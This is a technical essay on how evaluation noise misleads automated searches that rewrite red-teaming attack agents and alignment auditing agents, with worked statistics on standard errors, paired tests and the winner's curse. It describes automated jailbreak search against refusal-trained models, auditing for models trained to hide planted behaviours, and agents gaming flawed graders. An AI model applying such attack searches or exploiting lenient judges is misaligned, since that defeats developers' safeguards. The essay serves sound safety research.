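# Keeping evaluation noise from choosing the winner in automated red-teaming and auditing searches

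## How automated search rewrites attack and auditing agents

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With language models, this mostly means writing inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. People still do this by hand, but red-team agents now do much of the work. These are programs, built around one or more language models, that write an attack, send it to the model under test (the target), read the reply and try again.

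An alignment auditor investigates a model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about, such as a political slant that the model denies when asked. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that Anthropic's researchers built to carry out such investigations on their own. One advantage of agents is that they can repeat an investigation from the same initial state any number of times, whereas a human team that has found the hidden behaviour cannot look for it afresh. Researchers can therefore measure whether a tool helps the agents on average.

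Attack and auditing agents consist largely of text, including instructions, program code, tool descriptions and rules for what to try when. Researchers now use language models to rewrite this text in a loop. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that such methods share. A model proposes a new version of the agent, called the candidate, which runs on a batch of tasks. Each complete run against a target is called an episode and ends in a score. The search keeps the candidate if it scores higher than its rivals and discards it otherwise. The model then proposes another version, starting from the surviving one, called the incumbent. Only the text changes, while the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. For attack agents, the score usually rests on the attack success rate, which is the share of episodes in which a judge, normally another language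 model, finds that the attack worked.

### Two published search rules

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole attack systems. In each generation, a model reads an archive of earlier systems and their scores, then writes the code for three new ones. Each runs on 16 tasks drawn at random from the training part of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Only the system with the highest attack success rate goes on to a fuller evaluation on 50 tasks, and it enters the archive with the score from that evaluation. After ten generations and thirty candidates, the researchers test the best performer on tasks the search never used, repeating each test with three random seeds.

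The rule compares candidates only within a generation, so each generation's winner enters the archive even if it is worse than the previous winner. In the pseudocode, the 16 tasks are a subset of the 50 in the fuller evaluation. About a third of that evaluation therefore repeats tasks on which the winner has already done well, and only the other 34 tasks are new to it.

The search that Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, designed works on a single program. A coding agent reads the results of the last cycle, forms a guess about why the score moved, and edits the program. A fixed piece of evaluation code then runs the program for 300 seconds against one or more target models, and three judges from different companies vote on each attempt. The score is a composite:

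S = 0.60 × success rate + 0.10 × diversity + 0.10 × novelty + 0.10 × category coverage + 0.10 × target coverage

As printed, the algorithm keeps the edit of cycle *i* if it beats the previous cycle's score (S*ᵢ* > S*ᵢ*₋₁), and otherwise the agent reverts it. The previous cycle's score is the incumbent's score only if the previous edit was kept. Suppose the incumbent scored 0.70, and the next edit scores 0.50 and is reverted. If the edit after that scores 0.55, the agent keeps it because it beats 0.50, and the search has replaced a program that scored 0.70 with one that scored 0.55.

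The pseudocode may be shorthand, and the actual runs may have behaved more sensibly. The coding agent's written instructions are only to reset if the score is "equal or worse", without specifying worse than what, and the agent could look up the last surviving score in its log. But even if it did compare against that score, the score came from a single earlier five-minute run that the loop never repeats. The scoring standard also changes, because novelty is the share of prompts that do not resemble those of the last three cycles. The same program, run again unchanged, would therefore tend to score lower.

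Other groups have built similar loops. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent rewrites attack algorithms under a fixed compute budget, and the final test uses held-out targets. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) selects candidate attack skills by their success rate. Batches tend to be small because scoring is slow and expensive. In Gautam and colleagues' work, the judges alone accounted for 54 to 72 percent of the spending on model calls.

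### An auditing agent that a search could optimize

An auditing agent also needs a score, which is harder to get because nobody knows what there is to find in a real model. Researchers usually solve this by training a model to have a known behaviour for the agent to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how the researchers instilled it and how they trained the model not to confess.

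The investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a target and uses any extra tools the researchers have given it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten candidate behaviours. The run succeeds if a separate model judges that any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per target with each of 13 tool configurations, or 896 runs per configuration. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool.

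Sheshadri and colleagues designed these tools by hand, not through automated search. They tried out variants on 12 of the models with lightweight stand-in tests, because running the full agent for every design decision was impractical. But their setup already has the parts a search needs: an agent made of text, a set of targets, and a score that rises when the agent does better. Someone could now have a model rewrite the investigator, though that search would face the same practical limits on running the full agent.

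Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) apply such a search to software security in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*. A model rewrites the written procedure that an agent follows when it looks for vulnerabilities in open-source code. Their acceptance rule is more careful than the one printed for AutoRISE. In each round, the incumbent and the candidate both run on the same batch of up to ten new cases plus a quarter as many old ones, and the higher scorer is kept. A new candidate is first tested on the next batch, so that test does not consist of the failures that prompted it.

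A dozen cases is still very few. On 371 held-out vulnerabilities, one of the two agents found the known flaw in 23 with its evolved procedure and in 6 with an empty one. If the training cases were about as hard, even the evolved procedure would find less than one known flaw per batch on average. The score also gives half marks, which helps somewhat, but one or two cases must have decided many rounds.

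### Where chance enters a score

Run the same agent twice and it will usually get two different scores. This is evaluation noise, and it has several origins.

The first is which tasks are drawn, since some are far easier than others. In *AuditBench*, the default agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A batch that happens to contain more easy targets makes any agent look better. In AutoRISE, the program picks a target model at random for each attempt, unless the coding agent has changed that, so the mix of weak and strong targets varies from cycle to cycle.

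The agent itself also adds noise. A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so an attacker may hit on a good idea in one run and miss it in the next. The target's responses vary for the same reason, so an attack that worked once may well fail when sent again. Yuan and colleagues set the target's temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the variation in the target but leaves the variation in the attacker.

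The judge also adds noise. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had two models each judge the same 100 transcripts three times, and the verdict changed on 6 transcripts for one model and 4 for the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, measured variation from the agent and the judge separately. Across three complete reruns, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for one agent and 0.70 for another. Across three judgings of unchanged transcripts, it was 0.95 and 0.79. The paper describes both kinds of variation as small, which is fair for comparing models on a whole benchmark. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but in these results the judge's inconsistency matters about as much as the agent's.

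Finally, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retries, rate limits and slow responses in the infrastructure around the agent as another source of noise. These can affect a search with a fixed time budget, because slow servers allow fewer attempts in a 300-second cycle. AutoRISE counts a category of harm as covered only after three successes in it, so fewer attempts can lower the same program's score.

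### How large the error is

For a success rate there is a simple formula for the noise. Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, the one it would show over endlessly many episodes. A single episode scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent episodes divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

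SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

| Episodes | SE at 50% success | SE at 10% or 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 64 | 6.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

The error is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end. It also shrinks slowly with more episodes: halving it takes four times as many. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the truth, so an agent with a true rate of 50% can easily score anything from 25% to 75% on 16 episodes. (The formula assumes independent episodes. If a batch contains several runs on each of a few randomly drawn tasks, the true error is larger.)

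A search compares scores, and the difference between two independent scores is noisier than either score, by a factor of √2 if they are equally noisy. With a 50% success rate and 16 episodes each, the standard error of the difference is 17.7 percentage points.

Large effects can still be distinguished from noise. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, on one kind of target, the default agent found a planted hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 of 16 when it had an interpretability tool. That gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though they picked this case as a highlight. With each of three simpler tools, the agent scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, compared with 35.5% without them. Each score comes from 896 runs and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so these differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

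Most choices in a search fall in between. When Yuan and colleagues had the model write one candidate per generation instead of three, the search's best score was 6% lower, which they take as evidence that selection helps. Selection may help, but if each score comes from 50 tasks, as in the main runs, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single pair of runs can hardly settle the question.

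### Errors that do not average out

Zeng and colleagues model an observed score as the agent's true quality plus a noise term that averages zero. Running more episodes shrinks the noise but doesn't correct a judge that always errs in the same direction, because "true quality" here means the average score over repeated evaluations, which includes the judge's bias. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows formally that this bias remains however many samples one takes from the agent or the judge.

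Gautam and colleagues' first judging instructions counted a reply as a success even if the target merely discussed the topic. When checked against human labels, only about two thirds of the successes were real, and new instructions raised that share to 91.3%. Running ten times as many episodes under the old instructions would have reduced random noise but not corrected this error.

A judge that is equally lenient with all agents inflates their scores but still tends to rank them correctly. Leniency that varies by agent is the damaging kind. One judge examined in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on which agent produced them. A search can raise its scores by exploiting such a difference without improving the agent, and only a better judge can fix this.

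Noise is the more treatable problem, but it does a lot of damage if left untreated, because a new version of an agent can score higher than the old one without being better. If an incumbent and a candidate both have a true success rate of 50% and each is scored on 16 fresh episodes, they tie about 14% of the time, and the candidate scores higher about 43% of the time. A rule that keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the candidate in those cases. Over dozens of rounds, such a rule collects lucky versions along with good ones, and the reported scores drift above the true success rates (the winner's curse).

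## Measuring the noise before the search starts

The simplest way to measure how much a score varies by chance is to score the unchanged starting agent about ten times before the search begins. Each run should be scored exactly as the search will score its candidates, with the same batch size, task sampling method, judge and time limit. The standard deviation of those scores is the evaluation noise of a single search score.

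Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 software bugs and counted how many each run fixed. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. For one agent, it left the noise about the same and lowered the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

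How often a search goes wrong depends on the acceptance rule as well as the spread. You can measure this by replacing the model that proposes edits with a function that returns the incumbent unchanged, and running the rest of the loop as usual. Every candidate is then a copy of the incumbent, so every acceptance is false and any rise in the search score is noise. With 16 fresh episodes per version and a 50% success rate, a keep-the-higher rule should accept about 43% of the copies, as calculated earlier. A very different figure points to a fault in the loop, such as AutoRISE's novelty term, which would tend to mark down an unchanged copy.

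Most of this null run can be done offline. Once there are enough stored episodes of the starting agent, a short script can draw random batches from them and apply the acceptance rule thousands of times without running new episodes. Zeng and colleagues used a simulated null of this kind when estimating how good the best of 100 candidates was. When they simulated 100 identical candidates, each with a true success rate of about 49%, their estimate for the best one was 58%, compared with 62% for the real candidates. A simulation cannot reproduce slow servers or a drifting scoring standard, so a few real rounds are also worth running.

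### A frozen model that seemed to learn

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used such a control to audit models that train on their own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for three rounds on its own maths solutions, keeping only those that passed a filter, such as agreement with the majority of its answers. They also ran the same evaluation on a frozen copy, so any change in its score had to be measurement error. This training changes a model's weights rather than an agent's text, but the control works the same way for both.

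The researchers first used a common method, taking one answer per problem at temperature zero and listing the problems a model gains and loses. Between two evaluations on 200 problems, the frozen model appeared to learn 6 and forget 9. In a trained model, that would look like evidence that training destroys more than it adds. Much of the effect came from batching, where a server processes many requests together, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. When the researchers instead scored each problem by its success rate over 128 attempts, the frozen model showed one loss and no gains.

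Another common statistic counts a problem as a new ability if the model solved it in none of 128 attempts before training and in at least one afterwards. By that measure, 7 of the 25 problems the frozen model had not solved before counted as new abilities. The model solved each of the seven only once, so the obvious fix is to require two successes, which brings the false-positive rate to zero on this comparison.

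The two-success rule did not fix the problem. Each training run had begun with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, so the researchers had eleven such evaluations to compare, in 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, 5.8% of eligible problems still counted as new abilities under the rule, and 13.6% did in the worst pair. One self-training run had scored 4.8%, which is indistinguishable from noise against a null of 5.8%, though it would look like a small real gain if the null were assumed to be zero.

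A null is therefore an estimate with its own error. When Xu and colleagues used only four of their eleven evaluations, the result ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four. With nine, it stayed within two points of the value from all eleven. These numbers are specific to their statistic and problems, but they are a good reason to score a starting agent ten times rather than three.

The researchers eventually dropped thresholds. They pooled the eleven evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem, then compared each problem's later successes against it using an exact test that corrects for the number of problems tested. To check this method, they held out one baseline evaluation at a time and treated it as if it came from the trained model. The test found no gains in any of the eleven cases, but that result is still compatible with false alarms in up to 24% of evaluations.

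Some effects remained after the audit. Training on a stronger model's solutions improved 36 of 60 competition problems, compared with 19 for one run of majority-vote self-training. Self-training also did harm on a larger set of 1,163 problems, where two versions of it failed 106 and 88 problems that the model had solved before. The frozen model failed about 8 such problems when it had as many checkpoints as the trained models, but only 5 in a plain before-and-after comparison. A null run should likewise have as many rounds, and as many candidates per round, as the real search.

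In one error especially relevant to red-teaming, a probe of ten prompts that a model should refuse suggested that self-training had cut refusals by 10 points. A probe of 50 prompts did not confirm the drop, but it was still too small to rule out a change of up to about 11 points.

### More tasks or more repeats

Evaluation noise has a part that comes from which tasks are in the batch and a part that comes from rerunning the same task. Let *xᵢ* be the agent's chance of success on task *i*. The between-task variance *V*_b is the variance of *xᵢ* across tasks. The repeat variance *V*_r is the average of *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*), the variance of a single episode on a given task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a score from *n* tasks with *K* episodes on each:

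Var(score) = ( *V*_b + *V*_r / *K* ) / *n*

More tasks shrink both parts, whereas more repeats shrink only the repeat variance. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V*_b equal to 1/12 and *V*_r equal to 1/6. The standard errors are then:

| Tasks | Episodes per task | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 12.5 points |
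| 16 | 4 | 64 | 8.8 points |
| 16 | unlimited | unlimited | 7.2 points |
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 6.3 points |

Running 64 tasks once each gives a more reliable score than running 16 tasks any number of times, so for scoring a single agent, repeats help mainly when tasks are scarce. Tasks are usually scarce in auditing because each new target is a model that somebody has to train.

Related tasks also give a less precise estimate than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. The 56 targets in AuditBench share 14 behaviours, so if agents tend to do equally well on all the targets with a given behaviour, the benchmark's precision is closer to that of 14 independent targets than 56.

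The distinction also affects how to read a null run. If the starting agent always runs on the same tasks, the spread in its scores reflects only the repeat variance. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point over ten runs. The formula for 500 independent episodes gives 2.1 points because it also includes the between-task variance, which cannot appear when the tasks never change. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the smaller figure is right only for someone who cares about those particular tasks. Anyone who wants an agent that works on new targets needs to include both variances.

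Both parts can be calculated from per-task results. *V*_r is the sample variance over each task's repeats (dividing by *K* − 1), averaged across tasks. *V*_b is the variance of the per-task averages minus *V*_r / *K*. This method measures the repeat noise far more precisely than the spread of a few overall scores does. Ten overall scores determine their standard deviation only to within about a quarter. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks with five runs each, the estimate from overall scores had 500 times the variance of the one from per-task results.

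Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of repeat variance. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each question is either always right or always wrong. The repeat variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

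### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Running the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks cancels much of the between-task variance, because a task's difficulty affects both in the same direction. For each task, let *d* be +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, and 0 if they get the same result. The average of *d* is the measured gain, which estimates the true gain Δ. Let *q* be the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results.

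The variance of *d* is the average of *d*² minus the square of the average of *d*. Since *d*² is 1 when the versions disagree and 0 otherwise, its average is *q*. Over *n* independent tasks, this gives:

Var(paired gain) = ( *q* − Δ² ) / *n*

When two versions run on the same tasks, only the tasks where their results differ add noise to the comparison. The variance per task is *q* − Δ², where *q* is the fraction of tasks on which they disagree and Δ is the difference between their success rates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses this formula for loops in which Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, and reports values between about 0.03 and 0.2. For two versions with 50% success on separate tasks, the variance is 0.5.

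Pairing cannot cancel the repeat variance, because the two versions' results vary independently between repeats. Even identical copies disagree on a fraction 2*V*_r of tasks, or a third in Miller's example. Wang found that in paired comparisons between language models, the repeat variance is usually larger than the remaining between-task variance. Repeats on the same tasks are therefore much more useful for comparing two similar versions than for scoring one.

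Running the starting agent twice on the same tasks gives a first estimate of *q*. At the AuditBench investigator's success rates, two identical copies would disagree about 12% of the time on the planted concern for animal welfare and 39% on the habit of deferring to users, assuming every run on a given behavior had the same chance of success. An edited agent will usually disagree with the original somewhat more often than two identical copies disagree with each other.

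### How many episodes a gain requires

Suppose a test should wrongly find a difference between equally good versions at most 5% of the time, and should detect a true gain of Δ 80% of the time (80% power). The true gain must then be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring and rearranging gives the number of paired tasks:

*n* = 2.80² × ( *q* − Δ² ) / Δ²

With *q* = 0.3 and a true gain of 10 points, the comparison needs 7.85 × 0.29 / 0.01, or about 228 tasks. Both versions run on each task, which takes 456 episodes. Without pairing, at a 50% success rate, each version needs about 392 episodes, or 784 in total. The table gives the numbers for other gains under the same assumptions.

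| True gain | Paired tasks (*q* = 0.3) | Unpaired episodes per version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 51 | 98 |
| 10 points | 228 | 392 |
| 5 points | 934 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 5,879 | 9,811 |

Halving the gain you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. For example, in the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs over the 500 bugs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

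With a batch of 16 tasks and *q* = 0.3, no gain can meet this standard. The versions agree on 70% of tasks, so the candidate can gain at most 30 points, and a gain that large needs about 18 tasks to meet the standard. A search can act on weaker evidence, but it will then accept more candidates that are no better.

The saving from pairing depends on how similarly the two versions behave. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as a paired one. Kotawala also warns of a shortcut that gives only half the required sample size. The shortcut multiplies a sample size based on one version's variance by one minus the correlation between the two versions, which leaves out the other version's noise. For success rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation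 of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 tasks, but the correct number is 1,028.

### When the search itself varies

These calculations apply to two fixed agents. Comparing search methods is harder, because running the same method twice produces two different agents. Zeng and colleagues therefore split the variance of a reported score into the evaluation noise σ² and the run-to-run variance τ², the variance in true quality between the final agents of independent searches.

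They measured both for seven methods on up to six models and four benchmarks, in 1,030 complete searches. They ran each method at least 8 times per model and benchmark and scored every final agent 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks. They estimated σ² as the average variance among repeated scores of the same agent. To estimate τ², they subtracted σ² / *M* from the variance of the agents' average scores, where *M* is the number of times they scored each agent. Without that subtraction, τ² would include leftover evaluation noise as well as differences in quality.

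The standard deviation was 1.0 to 4.5 points for evaluation noise and 0 to 12.3 points from run to run. Each agent's repeated scores came from the same held-out tasks, so the standard deviations include only the variance between repeats, and scores on newly drawn tasks would vary more.

Zeng and colleagues then collected 171 results from nine papers that introduce such methods. The median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an estimate of variance. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods with 80% power, each method needs *N* independent searches:

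*N* ≥ 2 × (2.80 / Δ)² × ( τ² + σ² )

| Benchmark | Searches per method for a 3.4-point lead | With many scores per final agent | For a 1.2-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 | 33 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 | 152 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 23 | 3 | 181 |

The numbers assume one score per final agent, except in the third column, where repeated scoring has removed nearly all of σ². This helps most on Terminal-Bench, where evaluation noise accounts for most of the variance. One search there uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 of them would take about a billion for each method. Scoring the final agents again is much the better buy. On ALFWorld the final agents differ more in true quality, so only further searches can settle the question. (The single search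 in the SpreadsheetBench row should not be taken literally, since nobody can estimate run-to-run variance from one search.)

With one search per method and one score per agent, the best of four methods ranked first only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing. Experiments on the design of an attack search have the same problem. The 5-point standard error calculated earlier for Yuan and colleagues' test of one candidate per generation against three covered only evaluation noise, and run-to-run variance adds to that noise.

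### When the budget is too small for the gain

A team that can run 50 paired tasks per candidate can reliably detect gains of about 20 points. If it expects its edits to improve the score by 5 points, it should change the plan before the search starts.

One option is to try larger edits, for example by letting the proposer rewrite a whole strategy instead of one sentence. On SpreadsheetBench, Zeng and colleagues saw searches find a large gain more reliably than a small one. The original grading program read formulas as empty cells, so an agent gained about 30 points by writing plain values, and all eight searches with one method and model discovered this. After the researchers repaired the grader, writing plain values still raised the score by about 6 points, or two to three tasks in a validation set of 39, but only 2 of 12 new searches ended with an agent that did it.

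But the 30-point gain in that example came from a flaw in the grader. Across the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues repaired, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. When a gain is large enough to stand out from the noise, it is worth reading the transcripts before trusting it.

A finer score can help too, because an episode that ends only in success or failure carries little information. In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) built a loop that rewrites a summarizing instruction. The loop ran for 30 rounds without a clear decision, even though candidates scored higher on average. After they switched to a continuous score and a paired test, it accepted a large improvement in its first round. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much the finer score contributed.

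The finer score must still measure what the team cares about. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of an agent's checks that left error messages visible had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than task success. They recommend this measure only for diagnosis, because an agent can improve it without solving more tasks. Low noise also doesn't help if good edits barely change the score. If an auditing search gave partial credit for naming the right general area, the team would need to test whether agents that earn more partial credit also identify more of the planted behaviours.

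If neither change makes the expected gain detectable, it is better not to search. A loop that cannot distinguish good edits from bad ones will still produce a winner and a rising score, and it will use just as many episodes. Those episodes would be better used to test one or two hand-designed edits, comparing each with the starting agent on as many tasks as the budget allows.

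## Why the best score of a search is too high

Suppose a search scores several candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. The score *Yₖ* of candidate *k* is its true success rate *θₖ* plus noise *εₖ*:

*Yₖ* = *θₖ* + *εₖ*

The noise in a candidate's score averages zero if the candidate is chosen before anyone looks at the scores. But the search picks the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate is more likely to rank first on a lucky batch than an unlucky one. The noise in the winning score therefore tends to be positive, even if the scoring is unbiased.

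Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *w* be the candidate with the highest score and *b* the one with the highest true success rate. Then:

*Y*_w − *θ*_w ≥ *Y*_w − *θ*_b ≥ *Y*_b − *θ*_b

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true rate than *b*, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than *w*. Since *b* does not depend on the scores, the noise on the right averages zero, so the winner's noise on the left averages zero or more. The proof works for any unbiased scores, whether or not their errors are normal or independent.

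In 1984, Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a chosen option's actual value and its estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the average disappointment when all the options are equally good and the estimation errors are normally distributed. It is 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 16 episodes per candidate and a 50% success rate, the best of four equally good candidates therefore scores 12.9 points too high on average, and the best of ten 19.2 points.

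AgenticRed picks the best of three candidates on 16 tasks. If all three had a true success rate of 50%, the winner's score would be 10.6 points too high on average. Up to 3.4 points of that excess can carry over into the archive, because the 50-task evaluation reuses those 16 tasks.

The bias is smaller when the candidates differ a lot. A candidate that is far better than the rest wins almost regardless of the noise, so its score is nearly unbiased. (Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case were wrong, but their 2007 correction left the direction of the effect unchanged.)

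Errors that the candidates share also cause less bias. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, because it is too high unless both estimates are too low. If both estimates are always too high or too low together, the higher one is too high only 50% of the time, and choosing it adds no bias. This is a further reason to score all the candidates in a round on the same tasks.

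### How much of a lead is real

Hu and Tang model a round in which the candidates really do differ. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their true success rates, and *e* the standard error of each score. The variance of the observed scores is then *s*² + *e*², of which only *s*² reflects real differences. The real share is the reliability:

*h*² = *s*² / ( *s*² + *e*² )

If the true rates and the errors are both normally distributed, a candidate that scores 10 points above the group's average has a true rate that is, on average, 10 × *h*² points above it. Animal breeders use the same rule to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. The rule is also the basis of shrinkage, which corrects a noisy score by pulling it toward the average.

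Let κ be the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's expected lead over the group's average is then:

apparent lead = κ × √( *s*² + *e*² )

true lead = *h*² × apparent lead

Four candidates have success rates around 50%, with a true spread *s* of 5 points. With 16 episodes each, *e* is 12.5 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(25 + 156) = 13.5 points. The winner appears 1.03 × 13.5 = 13.9 points above average. The reliability is 25 / 181 = 0.14, so the winner's true success rate is only 1.9 points above average.

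| Candidates | Episodes each | Reliability | Apparent lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.14 | 13.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 16 | 16 | 0.14 | 23.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 256 | 0.72 | 6.1 points | 4.4 points |

Going from four candidates to 16 adds about 10 points to the apparent lead but only 1.4 to the true lead. Running more episodes cuts the apparent lead by more than half and more than doubles the true lead. A search with smaller reported gains may therefore be finding better agents.

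These leads are over the average candidate, but the decision to accept a winner depends on whether it beats the incumbent. The incumbent's score is also noisy, which adds error to this comparison. If the incumbent scores 10 points too low, every candidate in the round appears to gain 10 points more than it really does. This shared error doesn't change which candidate ranks first, but it can change whether the search accepts any of them. In Hu and Tang's runs, it made up 40 to 56% of the noise variance of the measured gains. Adding candidates does not average it out, because they are all compared with the same incumbent score.

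### A hundred candidates that are no better

If a search tries 100 candidates one at a time, all exactly as good as the starting agent, the result depends heavily on whether the incumbent keeps its old score. This example assumes normally distributed noise and no ties.

If it does, the search accepts a candidate only when its score is the highest so far. All orderings of the scores are equally likely, so the *n*th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*n*. Plus Magazine uses the same argument to count how often a place should expect a record year for rainfall. The starting agent's score is the first in the series, so the expected number of acceptances is:

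1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The final score is the highest of 101 draws, so on average it is about 2.5 standard errors above the true success rate. With 16 episodes and a true success rate of 50%, the final score would be about 81%.

The log of this search would appear to show progress. On average, two of the four acceptances come within the first ten candidates. The reported success rate reaches about 70% by then, 78% after 50 and 81% after 100. Successful searches often show the same quick gains followed by a plateau, so the shape of the curve is not evidence of progress.

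If the search instead rescores the incumbent for each comparison, the challenger wins half the time, so the search accepts about 50 of the 100 candidates. Lucky scores don't carry over to the next round, but each accepted candidate still appears, on average, 14.1 points better than the incumbent it replaces. The gains in the log would add up to about 700 points, which is impossible because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

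### Lock-in and drift

In that example, the choice of rule doesn't affect true quality because all the candidates are equally good. When candidates differ, each rule has a drawback. The table shows the chance that a search accepts a candidate scored on 16 episodes when the incumbent's true success rate is 50%. In the middle column, the incumbent has kept a lucky score of 13 out of 16, which is typical after 100 candidates. In the last column, the search scores the incumbent again on 16 new episodes. A tie counts as a rejection.

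| Candidate's true success rate | Against a stored 13 out of 16 | Against a fresh score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 23% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 43% |
| 60% | 2% | 65% |
| 80% | 35% | 95% |

The stored score keeps out bad candidates, but it also blocks real improvements. A candidate that is 10 points better than the incumbent has a 2% chance of being accepted, and even one that is 30 points better usually fails. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With fresh scores, the search accepts most of the better candidates, but also nearly a quarter of those that are 10 points worse, so the agent's performance can decline over time.

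AutoRISE risks lock-in if its coding agent compares each new score with the last surviving program's score. Wang, Ng and colleagues' search for security-auditing procedures runs both versions on every new batch, so its main risk is drift.

Researchers in noisy optimization have usually recommended fresh scores. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024) give the standard reason in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*: a search whose incumbent has an inflated score may get stuck for a long time because every new candidate looks worse. But later that year, two of them found a case where fresh scores do much more harm than stored ones.

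*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a simple algorithm that randomly changes a string of bits and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, but a noisy evaluation may flip some bits before counting. Antipov and Doerr prove that if the algorithm stores the current string's score instead of re-evaluating it for each comparison, it still solves the problem efficiently when a constant fraction of evaluations are faulty. With re-evaluation, the tolerable fraction falls roughly as the inverse square of the string's length.

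In the experiments with 512-bit strings and an average of one flipped bit per evaluation, the version with stored scores found the perfect string in every run. The version with fresh scores reached an average of less than 10% of the maximum score before the time limit.

The explanation is that fresh scoring can also score the incumbent too low, letting a worse string replace it. This happens often near the optimum, because most random changes there make the string worse. A stored score that is too high does less damage in this problem, because the algorithm can usually find a nearby string whose true score is that high.

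That last point may not hold for a search over agents. Antipov and Doerr's argument relies on mutations changing the true score more than noise changes the measured one. In the earlier example, the candidates' true scores have a spread of 5 points, while the noise on 16 episodes is 12.5 points. If luck has put the incumbent's score 31 points too high, no single edit is likely to produce an agent whose true score is that high. Their result is therefore a good reason not to assume that fresh scores are always safer, but a weak reason never to score the incumbent again.

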